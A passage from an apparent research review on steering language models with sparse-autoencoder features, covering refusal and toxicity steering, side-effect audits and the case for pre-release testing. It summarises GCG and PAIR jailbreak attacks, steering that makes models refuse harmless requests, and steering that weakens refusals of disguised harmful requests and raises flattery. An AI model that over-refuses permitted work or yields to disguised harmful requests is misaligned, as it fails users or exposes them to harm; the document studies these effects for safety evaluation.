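| None | 59.81 | 3.07 | 67.95 | 68.71 | 78.85 |
| 1.0 | 67.51 | 5.40 | 66.84 | 69.36 | 83.93 |
| 1.5 | 72.81 | 6.88 | 65.56 | 68.97 | 81.43 |
| 2.0 | 76.53 | 8.47 | 63.38 | 67.26 | 76.57 |
| 2.5 | 79.97 | 11.85 | 59.09 | 64.59 | 60.65 |
| 3.0 | 82.23 | 16.19 | 53.13 | 60.25 | 7.05 |
| 4.0 | 84.48 | 24.97 | 40.04 | 53.53 | 0.38 |

At 1.5, the model's refusal rate rose 13 points on unsafe prompts and 4 points on safe ones. Unlike the main Phi-3 feature, this one widened the gap between the two rates. The model lost about 2 points on MMLU and none on GSM8K. These side effects could be acceptable for some applications.

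When steering strength rose from 2.5 to 3.0, the GSM8K score dropped from 60.65% to 7.05%, while MMLU lost 6 points. A developer who tested only on MMLU would have missed the much larger loss in math performance. Anthropic's two ability tests did not include multi-step math, so its usable range of −5 to 5 might have been narrower if it had included a test like GSM8K.

The paper's summary table misprints the share of safe XSTest prompts that Llama refused at a clamp of 2.5. It lists 60.65%, which is the GSM8K score from the same row. The detailed table in the appendix gives 8.00%, the same as without steering. Over-refusal at that setting therefore increased on WildGuard but not on XSTest.

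### Toxicity in GPT-2 and Gemma

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) came to a more optimistic conclusion about general ability in *Breaking Bad Tokens*. They used steering to reduce profanity and insults in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, two small models without chat training. They ran a list of offensive words through existing SAEs, selected the features that activated on the most words, and discarded irrelevant ones by hand. To steer the models, they subtracted a feature's decoder direction from the residual stream, at strengths from 0.5 to 2.5 times the feature's maximum activation.

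The researchers had each model generate 20-token continuations of 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, then scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity detector. Steering every token worked best in most settings. It brought toxicity close to zero in GPT-2 at strengths of 2.0 and 2.5, and lowered the average score to 0.11 in Gemma. Ablating toxic features had a smaller effect, lowering the score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma.

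The steering that reduced GPT-2's toxicity also severely damaged its coherence. A language model rated the coherence of 250 continuations, and from a strength of 1.5 upward it judged nearly all of them incoherent. Incoherent text rarely contains insults, so part of the drop in toxicity may come from the model no longer writing sentences. Gemma's text stayed about as coherent as before at most settings. Goyal and colleagues suggest that Gemma's larger size or the different design of its SAE could explain the difference.

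Both models kept most of their benchmark scores across seven tasks, even at maximum steering strength. The largest losses were about 6% for GPT-2 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and about 2% for Gemma on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Goyal and colleagues take this as evidence that steering preserved the models' knowledge and reasoning.

For GPT-2, that conclusion is hard to reconcile with the incoherent text. A likely explanation is that the standard version of these tests only compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, so a model can pass without being able to write a coherent sentence. GPT-2 Small also does little better than guessing on several of these tasks, so its scores had little room to fall. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, had the model write its answers, including its reasoning for GSM8K. The two studies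 may have reached different conclusions about capability partly because of this difference in testing. An operator who plans to deploy a steered chatbot needs a test in which the model writes its answers.

When Goyal and colleagues replaced a Gemma SAE of about 16,000 features with one of about 65,000, steering the best single feature left toxicity 0.062 higher on average. The larger SAE had split the concept of toxic language into narrower features that each covered only some of the cases. Steering along the sum of the toxic features' directions reduced the difference to 0.01. This result weakens the hope, raised by both 2024 studies, that larger SAEs would make steering more precise. Steering a narrower feature may disturb the model less, but it may also miss more of what a safeguard needs to catch.

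The researchers also checked whether a steered chat version of Gemma could still discuss offensive language. When asked why slurs are harmful or where a swear word came from, the model gave much the same explanations as it did without steering, but censored or altered some of the offensive words. The researchers judged this by reading the answers and did not count errors.

### Refusal in Qwen3

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026) tested refusal steering on newer models, using SAEs trained on their chat versions. It steered one refusal feature in Qwen3-1.7B and one in Qwen3-4B. The table shows percentage refusal rates before and after steering, with the gap calculated as above. The mixed set combines harmless instructions with harmful ones from several benchmarks.

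| Model | Prompts | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | XSTest | 59.5 → 76.0 | 4.4 → 9.6 | 55.1 → 66.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | WildGuard | 26.3 → 40.1 | 4.3 → 18.3 | 22.0 → 21.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mixed set | 41.7 → 66.7 | 0.9 → 10.6 | 40.8 → 56.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | XSTest | 68.5 → 95.0 | 3.2 → 51.6 | 65.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | WildGuard | 40.5 → 54.9 | 4.4 → 30.7 | 36.1 → 24.2 |
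| Qwen3-4B | Mixed set | 76.0 → 93.0 | 0.8 → 28.5 | 75.2 → 64.5 |

In the larger model, steering raised refusals of unsafe prompts on all three sets but raised refusals of safe prompts by more. On XSTest, the steered model refused about half of the harmless questions. The smaller model did better, as the gap between its refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts widened on two sets and barely changed on the third. This fits the mixed results from Phi-3 and Llama. Steering a refusal feature can help a model tell unsafe prompts from safe ones or make it refuse indiscriminately, and the feature's name is not enough to predict which will happen.

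The researchers' stated goal was to make the model refuse whether or not a request was harmful, so over-refusal was a success by their standard. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" anywhere, which can misclassify an answer that apologizes and then complies. They also didn't benchmark general ability under steering, so they would have missed any losses like those seen in Phi-3.

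Refusals of unsafe prompts peaked at a steering coefficient of about 0.3 to 0.5 and fell to almost zero at higher values. An operator who turned up the feature in response to a new threat could end up with a model that refuses almost nothing. The researchers chose the steering strength using results on the same three sets of prompts, so performance on new prompts may be somewhat lower than the table shows.

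### Toxicity in models that read images

In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) extended the question to models that take images as well as text. They examined implicit toxicity, where an image and a text that may each look harmless convey something harmful together. They trained SAEs on LlavaGuard, a model built to detect unsafe content, and on the general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B. They then used a small classifier on the SAE features to estimate whether an input was benign, explicitly toxic or implicitly toxic.

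In LlavaGuard, editing a single highly ranked feature suppressed the signal for implicit toxicity, but the classifier also stopped recognizing benign inputs as benign. Clamping about four to eight features together suppressed the toxic signal without this side effect, though the useful range was narrow. The number of features alone does not determine the damage, since editing more features was more selective here than editing one, while the opposite happened when O'Brien and colleagues clamped two features to 12 in Phi-3.

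Qwen3.5 had no comparable range. Editing the one or two top-ranked features barely changed the classifier's signal for implicit toxicity. Clamping more features either left the toxic signal in place or disrupted the benign inputs as well. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could identify the type of input about 88% of the time, so the researchers could detect the safety signal without being able to change it selectively.

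Most of these measurements come from a classifier applied to the edited features, which makes some effects look stronger than they are. Deleting 5% of the features reduced the estimated probability of implicit toxicity from 87.3% to zero, but the researchers had ranked those features partly by their importance to that classifier. The effect on LlavaGuard's written output was smaller, and Park and colleagues describe those safety gains as modest.

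### Limiting when and how strongly to steer

O'Brien and colleagues also tested conditional steering, in which a separate classifier checked each prompt. They ran Phi-3 Mini normally on prompts classified as safe and clamped its refusal feature to 12 on the rest.

| Phi-3 Mini result, in percent | No steering | Constant steering | Conditional steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.33 | 96.02 | 85.90 |
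| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.03 | 68.36 | 9.10 |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.60 | 45.60 | 22.00 |
| MMLU | 68.80 | 35.98 | 66.19 |
| GSM8K | 82.50 | 35.56 | 84.69 |

This removed most of the side effects and kept nearly three quarters of the gain in unsafe refusals. It is the strongest evidence against the pessimistic reading of the Phi-3 trial, but much of the result is due to the classifier. The WildGuard classifier was trained for this kind of task, so it may do less well on prompts from other sources. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that disguised requests can also fool it.

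The trial also lacks a comparison with a simpler system that returns a standard refusal whenever the classifier flags a prompt as unsafe. That system would block every flagged prompt without any steering, while the steered model could still answer some of them. Steering might be useful for borderline prompts, where a firm refusal would be too blunt, because the model could still answer. O'Brien and colleagues propose this use but did not test it.

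Goyal and colleagues steered the model only when a toxic feature was active, changing either the whole input or only the tokens where the feature was active. This needs no separate classifier. In GPT-2, both versions kept the text more coherent than constant steering did, but they removed less toxicity. In Gemma, both came close to constant steering, and steering individual tokens at layer 20 gave the best conditional result. Toxic text that does not activate the feature gets through unchanged.

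O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplicative steering on Phi-3, multiplying the encoder's raw value for the refusal feature. In principle, this should not affect text where the feature is absent. A factor of 100 barely changed the benchmark scores but raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 21.60% to 32.80%, without increasing refusals of unsafe prompts. At a factor of 500, the model refused 74% of the safe prompts and its MMLU score fell to 1.80%. Since guessing would give about 25%, the model must mostly have failed to produce a valid answer. The encoder evidently gave the refusal feature a small value even on ordinary exam questions, and the large factor made that value big enough to disrupt the model's answers.

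Steering several features at lower strengths worked better against one type of attack. GCG attacks append a string of odd-looking text to a harmful prompt, optimized to make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here's". Against the unsteered Phi-3, these attacks succeeded 53.75% of the time. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped features 22373 and 20528 to 4, the rate fell to 13%, the MMLU score fell 3 points, and the GSM8K score did not fall. At 6, the rate was 3.25% and the MMLU loss was 7 points. However, the researchers had optimized the attack strings against the unsteered model, so the trial does not show how well the defense would hold against an attacker who knew about the steering and optimized against the steered model.

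The low clamp's benefit also did not extend to other attacks. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a harmful request until the target complies. Clamping feature 22373 to 4 reduced PAIR's success rate only from 91.44% to 86.88%. A clamp of 12 reduced it to 10.01%, but that setting also lowered Phi-3's MMLU score by almost half.

### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

The side effects of steering should be compared with those of the alternatives, the simplest of which is a written instruction. In the Phi-3 trial, a system prompt telling the model to be responsible and not to generate harmful content raised refusals of unsafe prompts on WildGuard by 11 points, much less than steering did. The prompt also did less harm to general ability than steering, lowering MMLU by under 1 point and slightly raising the other two ability scores. However, it caused more over-refusal than steering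 on XSTest, where the model refused 55.20% of safe prompts with the instruction and 45.60% with the feature set to 12.

Anthropic found something similar for political bias. Its researchers wrote five prompts each on abortion and immigration, ranging from strongly supportive to strongly opposed, and measured how each prompt affected answers on both issues. The table uses Durmus's figures for the percentage of answers against abortion and against immigration.

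| Stance in the prompt | Abortion prompt: against abortion | Abortion prompt: against immigration | Immigration prompt: against immigration | Immigration prompt: against abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly supportive | 13.05 | 40.85 | 6.4 | 38.7 |
| Generally supportive | 12.8 | 16.3 | 4.3 | 29.6 |
| Mixed or balanced | 46.5 | 34.2 | 24.2 | 50.65 |
| Generally opposed or cautious | 83.0 | 51.45 | 51.9 | 51.85 |
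| Strongly opposed | 68.05 | 48.45 | 55.2 | 51.0 |

The abortion prompts moved the abortion answers over a range of 70 points and the immigration answers over a range of 35, so the side effect was 50% of the target effect. The ratio was 44% for the immigration prompts and 43% for steering the feature for opposition to abortion. On this rough measure, steering was about as selective as prompting. The effects of prompting could also be erratic. A strongly supportive prompt on abortion produced far more answers against immigration than a generally supportive one, and the "generally opposed" prompt produced more answers against abortion than the "strongly opposed" one.

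These were instructions to adopt a political opinion, which a developer would rarely give a real assistant. Anthropic did not report a matching comparison for instructions to be impartial, although they would be the natural alternative to steering with its neutrality feature.

In AxBench, a broader comparison covering many everyday concepts, prompting beat every other steering method and fine-tuning came second. AxBench rates whether the output expresses the intended concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. These ratings capture the target effect and obvious damage to the text, but not worse math performance or an increase in refusals. The later finding that well-chosen SAE features can beat those baselines also concerns the target effect, and does not show how many side effects the better features cause.

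The toxicity trial is an exception, because steering at high strengths reduced toxicity more than prompting, fine-tuning on examples or direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers). The margin was up to 20%. But GPT-2 Small and the main Gemma model were not trained to follow instructions, which puts prompting at a disadvantage. For constant steering, Goyal and colleagues also reported the feature that reduced toxicity most, and the strengths at which steering won in GPT-2 made the text incoherent. The Gemma result is better evidence for steering because the text remained readable.

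CorrSteer, a 2025 method, selects SAE features by how well their activations correlate with correct answers. Its developers report about half the side effects of fine-tuning. This figure depends on which tasks they tested and how well they set up the fine-tuning baseline. Fine-tuning data can also include examples of behavior that a developer wants to preserve, such as answering harmless questions about killing a Python process. A fair comparison would match the two methods on the target effect, then test both on the same unrelated tasks, including some that require the model to write out its reasoning.

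## Safety audits and the case for requiring side-effect tests

The trials on bias and refusal mostly tested general ability and behavior close to the target. Steering can also weaken protections with no obvious connection to the purpose of the steering, and developers who do not test for this will probably miss it. The two most detailed audits of such effects used steering vectors built from example prompts rather than SAE features, so their results only partly apply to feature steering.

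### Steering one safety behavior and measuring the rest

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five published methods. Each run aimed to suppress refusals, reduce one of two kinds of bias, or reduce one of two kinds of hallucination (claims that contradict the supplied text or claims that have no support). The researchers then tested the steered model on 18 datasets, grouped into nine perspectives. Besides the steered behaviors, the perspectives cover reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgment, and social behaviors such as flattering the user.

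They use two scores. If y is the unsteered model's score on a dataset, as a fraction of 1, and y′ is the steered model's score, then

Effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) over the target datasets

Entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all other datasets)

Effectiveness is the share of the gap to a perfect score that steering closes. Going from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap, and so does going from 90% to 92.5%. Entanglement is the root-mean-square change in scores on the other datasets. Squaring makes a gain count the same as a loss, so high entanglement means that steering changed other behaviors, not necessarily that it made them worse. The average can also hide a serious failure. Entanglement is 10 points if ten datasets each change by 10 points, but it is also about 10 if nine don't change and one drops by 32. A developer therefore needs the individual results as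 well.

The table shows the main side effects for each purpose. Siu and colleagues give the sizes as percentages, but they appear to mean percentage points, since they report raw changes.

| Purpose of steering | Side effects |
|---|---|
| Suppress refusals | More flattery and more attempts to prolong conversations; moral judgment worse by up to 26 points; much more explicit bias in Llama, almost no change in Qwen |
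| Reduce hallucination | Political views moved up to 28 points to the left or 25 to the right, depending on the model |
| Reduce bias | Unpredictable changes in hallucination in Gemma and Qwen; less implicit bias sometimes came with more explicit bias |

Social behaviors were the most vulnerable overall, losing up to 76 points. Side effects also differed between methods with the same purpose. In Llama, one method for reducing unsupported claims also made the model contradict supplied text less often, while another made it do so more often. Steering sometimes moved the target behavior the wrong way, which makes the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement negative. Siu and colleagues publish this ratio for 44 combinations of method, model and target, and it is negative for nine of them.

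These side effects remained even after the researchers filtered out settings that changed the model too much on harmless instructions. They measured how far each setting shifted the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and discarded any setting that averaged more than 0.1. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Such a filter rejects the worst settings with little compute, but a setting that passes can still change how a model handles flattery or politics.

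Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the target cases. For refusal and hallucination, this caused less entanglement than steering on every prompt, with similar or better effectiveness. The method worked poorly for bias, because the bias questions looked so much like ordinary instructions that steering switched on too often. In Llama, conditional steering to stop the model contradicting the supplied text still made it more willing to answer harmful requests, more explicitly biased and worse at moral judgment.

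Reasoning appeared to be the exception, with entanglement below 2% in every case. This seems to conflict with the collapse in math scores that O'Brien and colleagues found in Phi-3 and Llama, but the two studies used different tests. Siu and colleagues used multiple-choice reasoning questions, asked for immediate responses, and limited answers to 64 tokens, so a model that can no longer carry out a long calculation might still pass. They also rejected settings that shifted the output too far, whereas O'Brien and colleagues deliberately tested strong settings.

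The social results are less precise than the others. Each of those datasets has about 110 test prompts, so a single score has a standard error of up to 5 points. Another language model also judged the answers. Siu and colleagues advise reading these results as trends. A 5-point change might be sampling noise, but a 76-point loss is far too large to be explained that way.

In the audit's refusal tests, Siu and colleagues steered the model only away from refusing, though most safety uses of a refusal feature would need to steer it toward refusing. They did not test that direction because they expected the model to refuse everything. The Llama trial by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that this is too pessimistic at low steering strengths, where refusals rose much more on unsafe prompts than on safe ones.

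### Three kinds of specificity

A narrower audit looked at a change that a developer might well want to make, which is reducing over-refusal. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, ask whether steering changes only its target, a property they call specificity. (This is a different Goyal from the first author of the toxicity trial.) They divide specificity into three kinds:

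- General specificity means that unrelated abilities, such as fluency and math, stay intact.
- Control specificity means that closely related behavior stays intact. A model steered to answer more harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones.
- Robust specificity means that this related behavior also holds up under unusual conditions, such as when someone words a harmful request to get around the model's refusals.

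The study used five methods to steer four chat models, with each steering strength chosen on separate validation prompts. The table shows the range of results across the methods, in points. A higher safety score means that a safety classifier found the model's responses less harmful.

| Model | Harmless requests answered, change | Safety on plain harmful requests, before | Change | Safety on disguised harmful requests, before | Change |
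|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | +4 to +10 | 97 | −10 to +1 | 55 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen 7B | +4 to +10 | 88 | −3 to +5 | 60 | −18 to −5 |
| Llama 3B | +16 to +32 | 95 | −8 to +1 | 92 | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2B | +9 to +18 | 92 | +4 | 60 | −16 to −10 |

Steering achieved its purpose on these requests and mostly preserved safety on plain harmful ones. General ability also held up, except that one method lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points. But safety on disguised requests fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. Llama 8B lost between a third and just over half of its earlier protection. A developer who checked only the target effect, MMLU and plain harmful requests would have approved most of these models.

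How the researchers tuned the steering helps explain this pattern. They chose strengths that made the model answer many harmless requests but few undisguised harmful ones, which protected control specificity but did nothing to protect the model against disguised requests. Even a method designed to preserve genuine refusals lost between 9 and 25 points. When Goyal and Daumé compared the activations in one layer of Qwen, disguised harmful requests lay close to harmless ones, so a push toward answering harmless requests would affect both. Developers could include disguised requests in the tuning, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the protection may not extend to new disguises.

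They found a similar problem outside refusals, when they steered models to rely on a supplied text over their own memory. The models kept their ability to answer from memory when no text was present, but irrelevant or misleading text caused errors more often than before steering.

Their survey of 12 earlier methods and benchmarks suggests such failures could easily have gone unnoticed. Eight included some check of fluency or benchmark scores, two checked a closely related behavior at least partly, and none tested whether that behavior held up under unusual conditions. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering for harmless purposes, such as following a format, can also weaken a model's refusals, and recommends adversarial testing of steered systems before deployment.

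### Side effects in fine-tuned models

The effects of steering can also depend on whether a model has been fine-tuned. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler and colleagues compared steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

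An overall score can hide this difference. Suppose a model gives 30 stereotyped answers, 50 unstereotyped ones and 20 irrelevant ones, and steering turns 15 of the irrelevant answers into unstereotyped ones. Stereotyped answers fall from 37.5% to about 32% of the relevant answers, which looks like less bias, but the model still gives 30 of them. Raedler and colleagues therefore call for measuring intervention fidelity, the degree to which an intervention affects a model as intended.

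They hypothesize that fine-tuning makes a model's internal directions less evenly spread, which entangles unrelated behaviors. Most public chatbots are fine-tuned, so whether or not this hypothesis is right, a good result on the base model is not enough to approve steering in the chat version. This matters for SAE steering because engineers sometimes steer a chat model with an SAE trained on its base model.

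### What carries over to SAE features

The direct evidence on SAE features comes mainly from the trials by Anthropic and by O'Brien and colleagues. Siu and colleagues used no SAE features. Goyal and Daumé left them out because earlier comparisons had found them weaker and because SAEs often lack a clean feature for refusal. Raedler and colleagues define steering broadly, as any change to activations while the model runs, so their result is not specific to SAE features.

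SAE steering should have the same type of problem, because additive steering works the same way whether or not the direction comes from an SAE. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) attributes spillover between behaviors to subspaces they share inside the model. An SAE direction that overlaps with a shared subspace would also cause spillover. Siu and colleagues suspect superposition is the cause, but they stress that their experiments do not establish this.

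There is no reason to expect an SAE feature to match these effect sizes, since entanglement varied widely even among vectors with the same purpose in the same model. A feature might overlap less with other behaviors, since sparse training is meant to separate concepts, or it might blend several concepts and do more damage. The audited models also had at most 8 billion parameters. Siu and colleagues found similar patterns in Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, which is some evidence that the results hold across sizes, but only within one family and a narrow range.

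Goyal and Daumé's categories fit the SAE trials. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped Phi-3's refusal feature to 12, the steered model failed on general specificity, measured with MMLU, and on control specificity, measured with safe prompts. It resisted attacks better because the steering pushed it toward refusal. The most useful missing experiment is to steer an SAE feature for an ordinary purpose, such as conciseness, and then run the full set of safety tests.

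### The argument for a requirement

A developer's pre-release evaluations describe the model as it was tested. Steering changes what every later layer computes, so a steered model is a different system even though its weights are the same. For example, clamping Phi-3's refusal feature to 12 nearly halved its MMLU score. The original score is a poor guide to the steered model, and so are the original safety scores unless someone shows that steering doesn't change them.

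Limiting the new tests to what a feature's label mentions could miss side effects. The label describes the text that activates the feature, but steering the feature can also change behaviors the label doesn't mention. In Anthropic's bias trial, for example, steering a feature for opposition to abortion also changed answers about immigration.

Some of these changes weaken safeguards, and this is easy to overlook. Users will complain about a chatbot that keeps mentioning a bridge, but ordinary users won't notice if it has become less resistant to disguised harmful requests. The first people to find out may be those trying to get around its safeguards. This step of the argument depends most on evidence from other kinds of steering vectors.

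Testing every possible setting in advance is not feasible. Anthropic's trial covered 29 features at nine strengths, or 261 variants. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 33.5 million features, which would make about 302 million variants at the same nine strengths. Excluding the roughly 65% of features that never fired still leaves about 106 million variants. Siu and colleagues estimate that one full evaluation takes one to three hours on a single GPU, which allows a rough calculation of the total GPU time.

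| Features steered one at a time | Variants | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 261 | 261 to 783 |
| About 11.7 million, without those that never fired | 106 million | 106 to 317 million |
| 33.5 million | 302 million | 302 to 905 million |

The tests in the middle row would take 12,000 to 36,000 years on one GPU, or one to four years on 10,000 GPUs. This estimate is based on small models and short answers, so testing a large model would take longer. It also covers only tests of one feature at a time. The features that fired form about 69 trillion pairs, and testing features individually does not establish how they behave together. In Phi-3, for example, clamping two refusal features together did more damage than clamping either alone.

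Testing a random sample doesn't solve the problem. Even if 300 randomly chosen variants all pass, about 1% of the 106 million, or more than a million variants, could still fail, and the developer wouldn't know which ones. The developer therefore needs evidence about the variant that users will get, either from testing it directly or from a forecasting method that has proved accurate on similar cases.

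This is an engineering argument. It does not depend on a law, a technical standard or a laboratory policy that demands such tests.

### Objections

Prompting and fine-tuning also have side effects, so singling out steering may seem unfair. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) found that language models prompted to make a text harder to read also tend to make it more formal. Newer and larger models were not meaningfully better overall at making the requested changes. In Anthropic's political tests, prompting was about as selective as steering. Siu and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety made models less safe.

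This objection is factually correct, but it supports broadening the requirement rather than exempting steering. The requirement should depend on whether a change comes after the evaluation. Developers usually fine-tune a model before they run the final tests, so those tests cover the effects of fine-tuning. An operator can add steering or a new system prompt later, and either change then calls for new tests. Strong steering may deserve more caution than a prompt because it can push a feature far beyond the values that occur naturally, but this reason mostly doesn't apply at low strengths.

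It may also be enough to test the finished system like any other product, without special rules for its internals. This is mostly true for a product with one fixed steering setting, because only one of the 302 million variants ships, and a full evaluation of it would take only hours, based on Siu and colleagues' estimate.

Testing is harder when users can vary the steering strength, as with the sliders that Goodfire proposed. Five sliders with nine positions each allow 9⁵ = 59,049 combinations, so testing them all would take at least 59,000 GPU-hours. A provider could restrict users to a few tested combinations, or steer only at strengths where tests of neighboring settings show little change.

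Ordinary product tests also measure only what their designers thought of. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to search for other changes. The original and the altered model answer the same prompts, which are grouped by topic. For each group, a language model proposes a difference between the two sets of answers. Another language model then uses that description to score new answers with their source hidden, and a statistical test removes differences that could easily be due to chance.

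To check the method, Pope and colleagues prompted a model to adopt each of 36 personas. In every run, the search identified the persona from prompts about other topics. Real interventions were harder to describe. After knowledge editing, which is meant to change specific facts, an average of 41 of 135 proposed differences passed the test on one set of prompts. The descriptions separated the two models' answers only moderately well, with an average score of 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers applied the method to knowledge editing, unlearning and training on reasoning examples, but not to steering. The method could make tests of a finished system more thorough, but it finds only differences that show up on the chosen prompts.

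A third objection is that few deployed systems use steering. The public record supports this, since the few documented live uses were short or experimental. This is a good reason not to treat side-effect tests as an urgent priority for the whole industry. The argument for testing still applies to anyone who deploys steering, and a requirement limited to steered systems wouldn't affect other developers. Auditors who use steering before a model's release also need some of these tests, because a side effect can lead them to misread how the model behaves.

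### A minimal pre-release test

A developer would first fix the configuration: the model version, the SAE, the feature, the strength, the tokens steered and any condition that switches steering on. The developer would then run the same tests on the steered and unsteered models.

| What to measure | Example | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Target effect | Refusals of unsafe prompts that played no part in choosing the feature | The feature worked only on the prompts used to select it |
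| General ability | Math problems with written-out reasoning, as well as multiple-choice questions | A collapse in math that MMLU alone would miss, as in Llama |
| Related behavior | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Over-refusal |
| Related behavior under pressure | Harmful requests in disguised wording | The losses that Goyal and Daumé found in all 20 combinations |
| Other safety behaviors | Flattery, bias, hallucination, and moral and political judgment | The entanglement that Siu and colleagues measured |
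| Nearby strengths | Slightly weaker and stronger steering | A sudden collapse just above the chosen setting |

The test should also include a random direction of the same length as a control. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports this comparison for a steering vector in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. As the steering strength rose from 10 to 40, the shift in the model's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, rose from 0.019 to 0.303. A random direction caused a shift of 0.011 to 0.181, more than half as much. Much of the shift would therefore have occurred with any direction of that length.

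The same work counts how many individual answers improved and how many got worse. At a steering strength of 20, 10.2% of answers improved and none got worse. An average alone could not show this, because a 10-point gain could also come from 30% of answers improving and 20% getting worse.

Small tests can miss real losses. In the same experiment, accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions fell from 42.3% to 40.0%, but this drop is only about one standard error of the difference, so it might be chance. An 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point loss at the 5% significance level requires about 9,500 questions per model if the steered and unsteered models get different questions. If both get the same questions and steering changes whether the answer is correct on 10% of them, about 2,000 are enough.

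## Why a feature's label does not tell what steering it will do

Thoroughly testing a steered model takes a lot of work, and developers could avoid much of it if they could predict the effects of steering a feature from its label. To label a feature, researchers usually run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and ask a person or another language model what those passages have in common. Some then steer the feature at one typical strength to see whether the output fits the label.

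The passages used to label a feature show only when it is active. In an SAE, its activation depends on the encoder weights wᵢ, while steering adds the decoder direction dᵢ to the residual stream. The effect on the output depends on how later layers respond to dᵢ, which the passages can't show. For example, a feature may be active on a word because later layers use that word to predict the next word. Turning the feature up would then produce the next word, not the word in the label.

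### Input and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured separately how a feature relates to the text that activates it and to the text the model writes under steering. For each feature, they began with the logit lens, which applies the model's last step directly to dᵢ, skipping the layers in between. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the 20 highest-scoring tokens form the feature's word list.

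To compute the input score, the researchers took 20 to 100 passages that activate each feature and picked out the token in each passage where the feature was most active. The score is the share of these tokens that are on this list. For example, if 37 of 45 tokens are on the list, the score is 0.82.

The output score comes from steering. The researchers gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature by ten times the activation of the most active feature on that prompt. They then found the listed token that the model ranked highest as the next token and computed

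P = (1 − r/V) p

where p is the token's probability, r is its rank and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. The models in this experiment have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the bracket is close to 1 for any likely token. The output score is therefore roughly the gain in probability for the best-ranked word on the list. Computing it takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU, or about 27 hours for an SAE with 16,000 features.

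Two features from Gemma-2-2B show how far apart the scores can be. The researchers had the model continue "She saw a" at increasing steering strengths.

| | "Primary" feature, layer 8 | "Hair" feature, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the word list | Forms of "primary" | Forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Low strength | A woman in the distance | A woman in the distance |
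| Medium strength | A teacher responsible for teaching her son | A girl whose hair was a mess |
| High strength | Repeats "school" | Repeats "hair" |

The "primary" feature is an accurate detector, and a label based on the passages that activate it would be correct. Yet strong steering raised the probability of a listed word by only about five in a million. At high strength, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the preceding word were "primary". Arad and colleagues counted the medium setting as having no effect, but the mention of a teacher in that output may be a weaker form of the same effect. The output score counts only listed words, so it does not capture effects of this kind.

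The "hair" feature, by contrast, steers well but has an input score of zero, so an engineer who looked for a hair feature by reading passages could easily overlook it. A few features score high on both measures, but they tend to promote words that commonly appear next to the main word. For example, steering a "contact" feature made the model write about "lenses".

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third showed the reverse. Middle-layer features tended to score low on both. This seems to conflict with the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, in which Anthropic steered a middle layer with striking results. A middle-layer feature may change the topic of a text without directly promoting the words on its list.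 A low output score is therefore weak evidence that a feature cannot steer, especially for a behavior like refusal that a model can express in many words.

### How much the output score helps

To test the scores, the researchers steered each feature on 50 neutral openings and counted listed words in continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 listed words across all features and 1.1 to 1.4 across features with an output score of at least 0.9. Dropping the same number of features at random did not significantly change the average. This test favors the output score because the score and the count use the same word list.

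The *AxBench* results are more independent because another language model rated the text without the word list. The table shows the overall ratings for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, original *AxBench* result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering, new run with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE steering, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
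| Prompting, original *AxBench* result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

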